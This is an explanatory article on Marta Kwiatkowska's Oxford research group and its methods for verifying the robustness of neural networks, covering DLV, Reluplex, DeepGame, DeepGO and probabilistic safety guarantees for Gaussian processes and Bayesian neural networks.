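# Marta Kwiatkowska's students and postdocs and the verification of neural networks

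## Who worked in Marta Kwiatkowska's group, and what problem did they take up?

Marta Kwiatkowska is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who works on automated verification, the use of algorithms to prove that a computing system behaves as it should. She took her doctorate at Leicester in 1989, taught at Birmingham from 1994 and moved to Oxford in 2007. The Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS* credits her with fundamental contributions to model checking for probabilistic systems. She also led the development of PRISM, a program that carries out such checks and has exposed flaws in real-world protocols. Around 2016 part of her group turned to neural networks. Xiaowei Huang, Wenjie Ruan, Min Wu, Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti, Andrea Patane and Emanuele La Malfa, who all took doctorates or held posts with her, worked on how to prove that a network's answer will stay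 the same when its input changes slightly.

Model checking starts with a system described as a graph of states and the transitions between them. The engineer writes the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, which expresses statements about what happens over time, and an algorithm then explores every possible execution. Kwiatkowska stresses on her Oxford research page, *Marta Kwiatkowska*, that this amounts to a mathematical proof, unlike testing. PRISM handles systems that involve chance. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's 2016 talk, *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, gives the example of checking that a car's airbag, once triggered, deploys within 20 milliseconds with a probability of at least 0.999.

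Self-driving cars prompted the group's move to neural networks. Kwiatkowska explained to general readers that engineers were proposing these networks for steering and for reading traffic signs, although nobody yet understood why they performed so well. The older verification methods did not carry over directly, because a network that recognises images, unlike an airbag controller, has no states that an engineer can list and no requirement that fits on one line.

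### One pixel in a traffic light

An image classifier reads a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a score for every class it has learned. Its answer is the class with the highest score. It computes the scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights from labelled examples, so no engineer writes a rule for what a red light looks like. Even a small network for handwritten digits has over 60,000 of these parameters, as Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues noted in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the group's verifier DLV.

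In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light from a 2018 paper by Wicker and colleagues. When a single pixel is changed to green, the network classifies the image as a green light. They concede that the case is arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real signs, and they show one on which somebody had altered the digit 3. Kwiatkowska still used the traffic light example in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, a 2025 lecture in Amsterdam, to show that neural networks can be unstable.

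The altered photograph is an adversarial example: an input changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the network gives it a different one. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define this using a "human decision oracle", a function H that returns the label a person would give. If H and the network agree on an image x, a second image is an adversarial example when it lies within a distance d of x and H gives it the same label as x, but the network does not. They keep the name only for historical reasons, since no adversary need be involved and the change could come from dirt on a lens.

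The distance between two images depends on how it is measured. One common measure is the largest change to any single value, another is the ordinary straight-line distance, and a third is the number of values changed. The altered photograph of the traffic light is almost identical to the original by the third measure, but its one changed pixel may be very different. A guarantee under one measure can therefore leave the network vulnerable to changes that are small under another.

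Local robustness rules out such cases around one image. A network f is locally robust at an image x with correct label y if f outputs y for every image x′ within the stated distance ε of x. The largest such ε is the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example.

A highly accurate network is not necessarily robust. In *When to trust a self driving car*, lecture slides hosted by the BCS, the British professional body for computing, Kwiatkowska asked after a run of bad news about such cars how this can happen "if we have 99.9% accuracy?" Accuracy is an average over a collection of images, whereas robustness concerns whether the network's decision on one image stays the same for all images close to it. A network can label every photograph in a test set correctly and still have an adversarial example close to each one.

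### Robustness in place of a specification

Verification needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. For a sorting routine, the specification is simply that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. Nobody can write a similar specification for "this picture shows a red light", because the ideal classifier would match human perception, which nobody can express as a formula. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote in the DLV paper that image classification tasks lack a formal specification "in the usual sense".

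They got around the difficulty by settling for a weaker property. They started from one photograph whose label is not in dispute and assumed that a person would give the same label to every image within distance ε of it. The property can then be stated in terms of the network's arithmetic, without reference to human judgement, and an algorithm can try to prove or refute it.

The proof's usefulness depends heavily on that assumption, which the user has to supply. If ε is too large, the region includes images that a person would label differently, and the network may be right to change its answer. If ε is too small, the proof covers almost nothing. Distance between pixel values is also a poor guide to what people see. The survey describes a driving controller that turned left instead of right after the researchers added rain to the scene. Rain can alter pixels all over the image, but it makes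 no difference to a human driver's decision. In the DLV paper, the user can partly allow for this by specifying "manipulations", such as scratches or a change of camera angle, that should not change the label.

A network can be robust without being correct. Under the survey's formal definition, a network is robust in a region if it gives every image there the same label, so a network that answered "red light" to every picture would be robust everywhere. Kwiatkowska and Zhang require the shared label to be the true one, which excludes that network, but their requirement applies only at images that someone has already labelled. The property has to be proved again for each new photograph the car takes. Local robustness is best read as a minimum that any trustworthy classifier should meet, chosen largely because it can be stated exactly.

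### Why passing tests is not enough

A tester would alter the photograph in many ways and run the network on each version, but the number of possible versions is huge. If each pixel in a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit may stay the same or go up or down by one grey level, there are 3 to the power of 784 possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. A person could hardly tell any of them from the original. If pixel values can vary continuously, the number is infinite. Huang and colleagues write in the survey that no practical algorithm can check them all one by one.

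Tests take less computation than proofs and can run on networks far too large for most verifiers. A test that finds one misclassified image inside the region falsifies the property, with that image as the counterexample. But no number of passed tests proves that the property holds, because the next image might fail. Verification means proving that the property holds for every input in the region.

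A toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each take any value from −1 to 1. It computes:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The property to prove is that the score y₁ is never below the score y₂. ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are at least zero. So y₁ is at least zero and y₂ is at most zero, which proves the property without running the network on any input.

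Inspection like this doesn't work for real networks, so the proof has to be automated. Kwiatkowska and Zhang prove the same property by bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits on the values the network can take over the whole region. They also prove it by constraint solving, in which they write the network as equations and inequalities, add the opposite of the property (y₁ < y₂), and let a solver search for numbers that satisfy them all. The solver finds that none exist, so there is no counterexample.

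A verifier can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe case, and complete if, given enough time, it returns "safe" or "unsafe" for every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness is harder to achieve. According to the survey, verifying even simple properties of this kind is NP-hard, which in practice means that the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

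Incomplete verifiers save time by approximating the set of outputs that the network can produce over the region. They compute a larger set with a simpler shape that contains all of those outputs. If every point in the larger set has the right label, so does every real output, and the verifier can return "safe". If some point has the wrong label, it may be one that the network could never produce, so the verifier has to return "unknown". An "unknown" takes up an engineer's time, but a wrong "safe" would defeat the purpose of verification, so researchers often give up completeness but are very reluctant to give up soundness.

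### The seven researchers and their funding

The roles, dates and thesis titles in this table come from the list of past students and staff on the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page.

| Researcher | Role in the group | Thesis under Kwiatkowska |
|---|---|---|
| Luca Laurenti | Doctoral student 2014–18, research officer 2019–21 | *Noise and Predictability in Molecular Systems* |
| Xiaowei Huang | Research officer 2015–17 | None |
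| Min Wu | Doctoral student 2015–20, research officer 2019–21 | *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* |
| Wenjie Ruan | Research officer 2017–19 | None |
| Andrea Patane | Doctoral student 2017–21, research officer 2020–21 | *On the Adversarial Robustness of Gaussian Processes* |
| Matthew Wicker | Doctoral student 2018–22, research associate 2021–22 | *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* |
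| Emanuele La Malfa | Doctoral student 2019–23 | *On Robustness for Natural Language Processing* |

Huang and Ruan joined as postdoctoral researchers. The other five took their doctorates with her, and all of them except La Malfa also appear on the list as later research staff. Laurenti's thesis, which Luca Cardelli co-supervised, was part of the group's older work on modelling biological and chemical systems, and he moved to neural networks afterwards. Wu began her doctorate before the group turned to neural networks, and she co-wrote the DLV paper with three others.

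Judging by their titles, the other theses broadened the problem over time. Wu studied ordinary networks. Patane then studied Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, used to make predictions with a measure of uncertainty. Wicker studied Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. La Malfa moved to language, where it is much less clear what counts as a "small change" to the input.

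Two grants paid for most of this. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded Mobile Autonomy, a programme on robots and self-driving vehicles, from 2015 to 2021. The engineer Paul Newman led it, and Kwiatkowska was a co-investigator. Her part was the theme "Safety, Trust and Integrity". Its aims in the University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* concern embedded software, such as ensuring that a robot's program does not crash during a parking manoeuvre. They do not mention neural networks, but the grant supported the DLV paper and Ruan's post. It also supported Huang's post, together with an earlier European grant called VERIWARE.

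FUN2MODEL was Kwiatkowska's own project and focused on neural networks from the start. The European Research Council funded it with an Advanced Grant, worth 2.4 million euros over five years according to the University of Oxford's announcement, and work began in October 2019. The project was to bring a "fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods", according to its description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. In keeping with that aim, the grant paid for the research posts of Laurenti, Patane and Wicker. It also covered part of La Malfa's doctorate. Adversarial examples were still described as "poorly understood" in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which runs to March 2024.

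Other Oxford groups, such as those of Daniel Kroening and Alessandro Abate, also worked on verification, and researchers from different groups wrote papers together. Kroening co-wrote the 2018 survey with Huang, Ruan and Wu, and CORDIS's list of FUN2MODEL publications includes work on Bayesian neural networks that Abate co-wrote with Wicker, Laurenti and Patane. Kwiatkowska's group trained others besides the seven, including the doctoral students Clare Lyle, Pascale Gourdeau and Benjie Wang and the postdoctoral researcher Xiyue Zhang, who co-wrote *When to Trust AI* with Kwiatkowska.

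## How did the group's first methods check that a network's decision is safe?

The group's first method was DLV (Deep Learning Verification), which Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Wu released in 2016 and presented the next year at CAV, a leading verification conference. DLV searches the region around an image for an adversarial example. If the search covers the whole region and finds none, the network is safe there. The region can contain infinitely many points, and DLV and its two successors differ mainly in how they handle this.

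### Searching a region in steps

The user supplies the image, the region around it and the manipulations that should not change the label. Huang and colleagues treat these manipulations as steps of a fixed size, such as making one pixel slightly brighter. DLV applies the manipulations to the image, then to each of the results, and repeats this until every path has left the region. The points along these paths form a grid, and DLV runs the network on each point to check whether the label has changed.

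The search checks only points on a grid, and two theorems set out when the gaps between those points matter. By Theorem 1, if the network gives the same label everywhere in the region, the search will find no change of label, whichever manipulations the user picked, because the grid points lie inside the region. Theorem 2 gives the useful converse. If the search finds no change, the whole region is safe, provided the manipulations are "minimal". A manipulation is minimal if no point part-way along the step has a label that differs from the labels at both ends, so checking the two ends is enough.

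For digital images, minimal manipulations always exist, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and nothing lies between one grey level and the next. But a search in such small steps would have to cover an astronomical number of possible images, and Huang and colleagues call it "exhaustive, albeit impractical". Larger steps make the search feasible, although for a deep network it is generally intractable to determine whether they are minimal.

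### Refining the steps layer by layer

DLV partly addresses this by repeating the search in deeper layers of the network. The numbers that a layer computes are its activations, and each one is a dimension of that layer. After searching one layer, DLV carries the region forward to the next and chooses new manipulations there, small enough that a chain of them reproduces each manipulation from the layer before. The steps in each chain give DLV new points to check. DLV stops when it finds an adversarial example or reaches the output layer.

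DLV uses Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers and other data can be satisfied. Z3 finds step sizes that make the new manipulations a refinement of the old ones. DLV also uses it to work backwards from a set of activations to an input that would produce them. If there is no such input, DLV discards the point.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the refinement on a small network that labels points in a plane as above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 20 neurons each and is more than 99% accurate. They took the point (3.59, 1.11) and the square around it in which each coordinate changes by at most one unit. Steps of one unit give nine points to check: the centre, the four corners and the middle of each side. The network gives all nine the same label, so the search of the input layer finds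 nothing wrong, even though parts of the square have the other label.

DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, selected two of its 20 neurons and varied their activations by up to 3.6 and 3.52. These changes amount to finer steps in the original plane, and one of them reaches a point with the other label. So the one-unit steps were not minimal, and passing all nine checks had not proved that the whole square was safe.

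### DLV on image networks

The researchers ran DLV on a laptop, on networks of very different sizes. Their network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had 600,810 parameters. DLV could change up to 150 of the 21,632 activations in its first hidden layer. For most images, DLV found a way to change the label by altering at most 100 activations, and for some, at most 30. When the researchers allowed only 40 changes, DLV could check every layer and report that some images were safe.

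A network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, had about 1.25 million parameters. Finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per image. The network's label for one photograph of a car stayed the same with up to 125 changed activations, but changed to "truck" with 145.

The largest test used VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV made VGG16 classify one street sign as a birdhouse by changing 6,346 activations in the second layer. For another street sign, DLV found no adversarial example when it could change 20,000 activations, and reported the image safe.

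Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks, which are algorithms that look for adversarial examples without trying to prove that none exist. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, according to a linear approximation. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) finds and changes the pixels that most affect the output. The table gives results for 500 random MNIST images, with straight-line distances averaged over the images on which each method succeeded.

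| Method and setting | Images with an adversarial example found | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 |
| FGSM, step 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 |
| FGSM, step 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 |
| DLV, up to 75 activations | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| DLV, up to 150 activations | 79% | 0.22 |
| DLV, up to 450 activations | 98% | 0.27 |
| JSMA, pixel change 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 |
| JSMA, pixel change 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 |

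At the settings where all three nearly always succeeded, JSMA needed the smallest changes, followed by DLV. DLV took one to two minutes per image, and FGSM was much faster. In this experiment DLV followed a single path through the features of each image instead of trying every order, so the table measures how well it works as an attack and gives no evidence about the proofs.

### How much a "safe" verdict covers

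The second layer of VGG16 has 3,211,264 dimensions, and for the street sign that DLV reported safe, the search involved 20,000 of them, or about 0.6%. DLV did not manipulate the rest, so it could have missed an adversarial example that depends on them. As a rule of thumb, it picks the dimensions whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that they carry the most explicit information about the image.

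Even 20,000 dimensions are far too many to search together, so DLV splits them into small groups called features, with five dimensions each in the image experiments, and searches one feature at a time. This replaces a single problem of size around 2 to the power of 20,000 with 4,000 problems of size around 32. The saving depends on assuming that features are independent, so DLV can miss a label change that happens only when two features take particular values together.

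The refinement is also looser in practice than in theory. Exact refinement produced steps so small that they required an unacceptable amount of computation, so Huang and colleagues allowed a tolerance. In the image experiments they set it to 1.0, as large as the starting step. They concede in their conclusion that verification is still exponential in the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images".

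Two reviews describe DLV's guarantee differently, and both are correct. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls the method sound and complete, meaning that if it finds no adversarial example, there is none "for the region and the manipulation set considered". This guarantee is relative to the chosen manipulations. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers the region itself and warns that DLV can miss violations there unless the grid is fine enough. Most users care about the region, and for them DLV is more convincing when it finds an adversarial example than when it finds none, because an adversarial example is real however coarse the grid.

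### Reluplex, a proof without a grid

Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford made much the same criticism in *Reluplex* (2017), presented at the same conference. They objected that a "safe" answer from DLV holds only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. Their own method handles the network's arithmetic directly, over continuous values rather than a grid.

Reluplex is an SMT solver built for networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU. Once the choice of which ReLUs output zero is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method solves quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs allows 2^300 such choices. Reluplex avoids trying them all by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to be mismatched, then repairing them. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. The researchers found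 that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and either recommends a turn or reports "clear of conflict". The properties they checked went well beyond local robustness. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For another property, Reluplex took about 11 hours to find a counterexample, which confirmed a fault that had also shown up in simulations. Reluplex can also check local robustness, and it can narrow down the maximal safe radius by trying several distances. For one input, the radius lay between 0.025 and 0.05.

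The same experiments help explain why DLV works layer by layer. Katz and colleagues gave Z3, the solver that DLV uses, eight simple properties of whole ACAS Xu networks to check. Z3 settled none of them within four hours, while Reluplex settled each in 93 seconds or less.

Reluplex could handle only ReLU networks, and Huang and colleagues doubted that it would scale, since their MNIST network had 630,016 ReLU nodes. It also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that true soundness therefore remained a future goal. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplemented both methods, found that complete methods are slower than incomplete ones on larger networks. Researchers still build on Reluplex, most recently in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition.

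### Bounding the maximal safe radius with a game

Whether a region is safe depends on how large the user made it. The group next estimated the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example. La Malfa later applied this measure to text. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the radius, since the nearest one can't be further away. A lower bound is harder to find because it requires a proof that no adversarial example lies within some distance of the input.

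The group searched for upper bounds first. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) treats the search as a game between two players who take turns. The first picks a feature of an image, which is a visually prominent patch identified by SIFT, a standard computer vision technique. The second picks pixels within that patch and changes them. The method needs no knowledge of the network's weights and sometimes found adversarial examples in under a second. Wicker was a visiting undergraduate at the time.

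In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) extended the game and added the lower bound. Like DLV, their tool DeepGame checks points on a grid. It adds a way to account for the inputs between those points, using a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

A network's margin is its score for the chosen class minus its score for the closest rival, so the label cannot change while the margin stays positive. Suppose, for example, that the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4 and that the grid points lie on a line, 0.1 apart. Every point between them is within 0.05 of a grid point, so the margin there is at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 lower than at that grid point. If the margin is above 0.2 at every grid point, it is also positive everywhere in between, and a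 finite number of checks has covered infinitely many points. Huang and colleagues point out in their 2018 survey that a Lipschitz constant can thus guarantee the minimality that DLV had to assume.

The gaps grow with the number of dimensions. A point can be at most half a grid cell's diagonal from the nearest grid point, and for straight-line distance the diagonal is the spacing times the square root of the number of dimensions. A 28-by-28-pixel digit has 784 dimensions, so with the same spacing of 0.1 the half-diagonal is 1.4, and the margin would have to be above 5.6. Wu and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1, so the margin cannot be that large. Even if the network were completely confident at every grid point, the spacing would have to shrink to about 0.018, which means more than 50 possible values for each of 784 pixels. The margin also falls to zero at the boundary between two classes,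 so the condition can hold only in the part of the region away from any such boundary.

DeepGame tightens an upper and a lower bound on the radius. For the upper bound it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that plays random games from the most promising positions and keeps the best result. The two players cooperate to reach an adversarial example as close to the original as possible. For the lower bound it uses Admissible A\*, which searches the grid outwards from the image. At each point it divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant to get a distance within which the label cannot change, and uses that distance to select the next point to search. Once it has checked every grid point up to some distance without finding an adversarial example, that distance becomes the new lower bound, subject to the error from the grid spacing. The user can stop at any time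 and keep both bounds.

The players can also compete, with one choosing features to keep the other from reaching an adversarial example. The result shows whether some part of the image is robust to changes when an attacker can alter only that part.

The main theoretical result is that, if the grid is fine enough for the network's Lipschitz constant, the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the maximal safe radius by at most half a cell's diagonal. In practice, the search rarely reaches this accuracy. For one MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound after a few iterations was 2.84, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. Improving the upper bound took minutes per iteration, and improving the lower bound could take hours. Wu and colleagues prove that the computing time grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. When they fixed the amount of computation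 and let more of the image vary, the bounds moved further apart.

The upper bounds were more useful. With a variant of the search that does not compute a lower bound, DeepGame found adversarial examples for MNIST that changed 6.1 pixels on average and took about 4 seconds each, compared with 13 pixels and 3 minutes for DLV. Wu and colleagues also tested the network that won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs. They took 500 images that the network did not already classify as green and made it classify all of them as green by changing an average of 3.23 of the 37,632 input values.

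### Finding the worst case by optimisation

In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) used the Lipschitz constant without a fixed grid. Their tool, DeepGO, computes the lowest and highest values of an output within a region of inputs. If the lowest score for the right class is above the highest score for any other class, the network is safe in that region.

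Suppose that only one input varies, that the score for the right class has a Lipschitz constant of 4, and that the score is 0.9 at input 0 and 0.8 at input 0.1. Between these points, the score cannot fall below the lines that descend from each point with a steepness of 4. The lines form a V-shaped dip with its bottom at input 0.0625 and height 0.65, so the score is at least 0.65 throughout the interval. DeepGO then runs the network at 0.0625, which replaces the dip with two shallower ones, and continues with whichever dip is deepest. The bottom of the deepest dip is a lower bound on the minimum score, and the lowest score seen so far is an upper bound. The search ends when the two bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance. DeepGO therefore runs the network more often where the score might be low, instead of at evenly spaced inputs as a uniform grid would.

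With several inputs, DeepGO nests the searches. To evaluate one value of the first input, it has to find the minimum over the second, which requires the minimum over the third, and so on. Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete in the number of input dimensions that change. This complexity does not depend on the number of neurons, because DeepGO only runs the network and does not encode it as equations. DeepGO also works with sigmoid, max-pooling and softmax layers, which Reluplex could not handle.

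Their main experimental result was DeepGO's speed on small problems. On six networks with two inputs each, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average. Reluplex timed out on four of the six and was nearly 100 times slower on the others. Ruan and colleagues took the Reluplex figures from another paper, which reported runs on a more powerful computer, so DeepGO had no hardware advantage. However, the choice of problem favoured DeepGO, because two inputs are close to the best case for nested search.

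For images, they had to shrink the problem, reducing MNIST digits to 14 by 14 pixels and letting only 8 of the 196 pixels vary, each anywhere from black to white. One network classified an image as a 0 with 99.95% confidence. DeepGO showed that no change to a chosen group of 8 pixels could lower that confidence below 74.36%. This left at most 25.64% for any other digit, so the network was safe against every such change. None of the seven networks they tested was safe for all the images and pixel groups.

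If the Lipschitz constant is too low, the lines fall too gently and the "lower bound" can end up above the true minimum, which would invalidate the proof. A constant that is much too high makes the search slow. DeepGO can estimate the constant during the search by multiplying the steepest slope seen so far by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the estimate ends up high enough as the number of points goes to infinity. But a real search stops after finitely many points and might miss a steep stretch between two of them, so a "safe" verdict could be wrong. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same update rule. A constant computed from the network's weights avoids this risk but is usually larger, which makes the search slower.

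With DeepGO, the bottleneck became the number of inputs that may vary instead of the size of the network. The method therefore suits a controller that reads a few sensors much better than a network that processes camera images. Letting every pixel of even a 14-by-14 image vary would require 196 nested searches, whereas bound propagation, which today's leading verifiers rely on, can handle all the pixels at once.

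## How did Laurenti, Patane and Wicker give guarantees for models that express uncertainty?

DLV, DeepGame and DeepGO all check a network with fixed weights, which is either robust around an image or not. Laurenti, Patane and Wicker worked on Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, which cover many possible functions at once, each with some probability. Training uses data to narrow a broad prior distribution over these functions to a posterior distribution. Some of the remaining functions may be robust around an image while others are not, so the useful question is how likely the model is to be robust there.

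Checking each input separately doesn't answer this. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) give the example of ten inputs, each with a 0.85 probability that its output is safe. If the outputs are independent, the probability that all ten are safe is 0.85^10, or about 0.197. In a real model, neighbouring outputs tend to rise and fall together, so that probability would usually be between 0.197 and 0.85. A region of images contains infinitely many inputs, and a guarantee has to cover them all jointly.

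### Bounding the largest change in a Gaussian process

Gaussian processes were easier to start with because exact formulas give the mean and variance of the prediction at any input. Laurenti and Patane, working with Cardelli and Kwiatkowska, took a test input x\*, a region T around it and a threshold δ. They asked how likely it is that the output at some point of T is more than δ below the output at x\*. If the output is the score for the correct class, this is the chance that some small change to the image causes a large loss of confidence.

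The exact distribution of the largest drop is known only for a few special Gaussian processes, so they proved an upper bound:

probability ≤ exp(−η² / 2ξ)

Here ξ is the largest variance, over the region, of the difference between the output at x\* and the output at another point. η is δ minus both the largest drop in the mean prediction and an allowance for random variation around the mean. The allowance comes from Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the average size of the largest random drop. The exponential comes from the Borell-TIS inequality, by which the maximum of a Gaussian process rarely exceeds its average by much.

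Suppose that δ is 0.4, the mean drops by at most 0.04 and the allowance is 0.06. Then η is 0.4 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.3. If ξ is 0.01, the bound is exp(−4.5), so the chance of a drop larger than 0.4 anywhere in the region is at most 1.1%. If the bound on the mean's drop and the allowance add up to more than δ, the theorem gives no bound. This is more likely in large regions with many dimensions, where the allowance is bigger.

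The quantities in the formula are maxima over the region, and the computation needed to find them precisely can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cardelli and colleagues therefore varied only small patches of each image, selected with SIFT, as Wicker had done in his game-based method. They trained on 1,000 MNIST digits and examined 14 patches in three test images. When they raised the permitted change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.15, the bound almost doubled for some patches and barely increased for others.

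They also tested a popular defence, rejecting any input on which the model is unusually uncertain. As they added training data, the highest variance near a test image rose relative to the variance at the image itself, which should make altered images easier to spot. But as they added layers to the corresponding neural network, this ratio fell quickly, so the defence may work less well for deep networks.

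A Bayesian neural network behaves more and more like a Gaussian process as its layers get wider. But nobody could bound the difference between the two for a network of finite width, so the guarantee for Gaussian processes did not apply to such networks. The group needed methods that worked on Bayesian neural networks directly.

### Sampling networks and verifying each one

Drawing one set of weights from the posterior gives an ordinary network, which existing tools can verify. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues drew many networks, used DeepGO to check each around the same image, and recorded the fraction that passed. Laurenti, Patane and Wicker contributed equally to this paper.

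The fraction is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and its accuracy depends on the number of networks sampled. The researchers wanted an error of at most 0.075, with at most a 7.5% chance of exceeding it. A standard formula, the Chernoff bound, gives the required number as ln(2/0.075) / (2 × 0.075²), which rounds up to 292 networks. Fewer are enough when nearly all the networks pass or nearly all fail. The method recalculates the required number after each sample, and it needs at most 181 networks if the probability is clearly above 0.9.

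The main experiment used a network with 512 hidden neurons that tells ones from sevens. DeepGO could handle only a small patch of each image. The researchers compared three ways of approximating the posterior, which is too complicated to compute exactly:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the true posterior, but it is very slow for large networks.
- Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight.
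- Monte Carlo dropout switches parts of the network off at random.

As the region grew, the probability of robustness fell gradually with HMC but jumped from 1 to 0 with dropout, much as it would for a single ordinary network. This suggests that dropout underestimates the model's uncertainty.

For full-size MNIST digits and for traffic signs, the researchers replaced DeepGO with attacks on each sampled network. This let them study a traffic-sign network with over four million weights. But an attack can miss adversarial examples, so these results estimate how often one kind of attack fails, which may be well above the probability of robustness.

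Even with a proper verifier, the method leaves a margin of error. By the Chernoff formula, reducing it from 0.075 to 0.001 would require verifying about 1.6 million networks. The estimate could still be wrong, which is a problem for a system such as an aircraft controller.

### Adding up the probability of safe weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, removed the sampling error. For a region T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, they define probabilistic safety as

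P_safe(T, S) = Prob(for every x in T, the output f^w(x) is in S)

where the probability is over the weights w. Each set of weights either passes or fails for the whole region, so P_safe is the total probability of the weights that pass. Finding all of them is intractable, but any collection of weights that provably pass gives a lower bound.

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put an interval around each weight. The intervals together form a box of possible networks.
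2. Use bound propagation to compute limits on the output for every input in T and every network in the box.
3. Keep the box if those limits lie inside S, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat many times, merge boxes that overlap so that no weights count twice, and add up the probabilities of the boxes.

For example, a toy network might have one weight w and output wx. The weight follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output must stay between 0.5 and 1.5. For the box of weights from 0.7 to 1.3, the smallest possible output is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the largest is 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43, so every weight in the box is safe. The box contains 86.6% of the probability, so P_safe is at least 0.866.

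A second box, from 0.56 to 0.7, gives outputs between 0.504 and 0.77 and is also safe. Adding it raises the bound to about 0.919. This case is simple enough to calculate the exact answer. The safe weights run from 0.556 to 1.364, and their probability is about 0.952. More boxes would bring the bound closer to that value, but bigger boxes might not, because a box from 0.7 to 1.4 allows an output of 1.54, and the algorithm would discard the whole box even though most of its weights are safe.

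Bound propagation is harder here than in an ordinary network because each layer multiplies weights by the previous layer's values, and both are uncertain. The simpler version, interval bound propagation, needs only four multiplications per weight, because the product of two intervals is smallest and largest at their endpoints. Linear bound propagation replaces the fixed limits with linear functions, which follow the network more closely but take longer to compute.

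The researchers compared the two on a Bayesian network for avoiding mid-air collisions. It had four inputs, 512 hidden neurons and nine possible recommendations, and was 91% accurate. Each requirement below applies to every flight situation in a chosen region.

| Requirement | P_safe at least, interval bounds | Time | P_safe at least, linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend descending | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
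| Always recommend climbing | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| Never recommend descending | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| Never recommend climbing | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

The linear bounds took about five times as long and gave a small improvement. Wicker and colleagues used interval bounds to test 100 MNIST images. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they certified a P_safe above 0.9 for more than half of the images. With 512 neurons per layer, the certified values were within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

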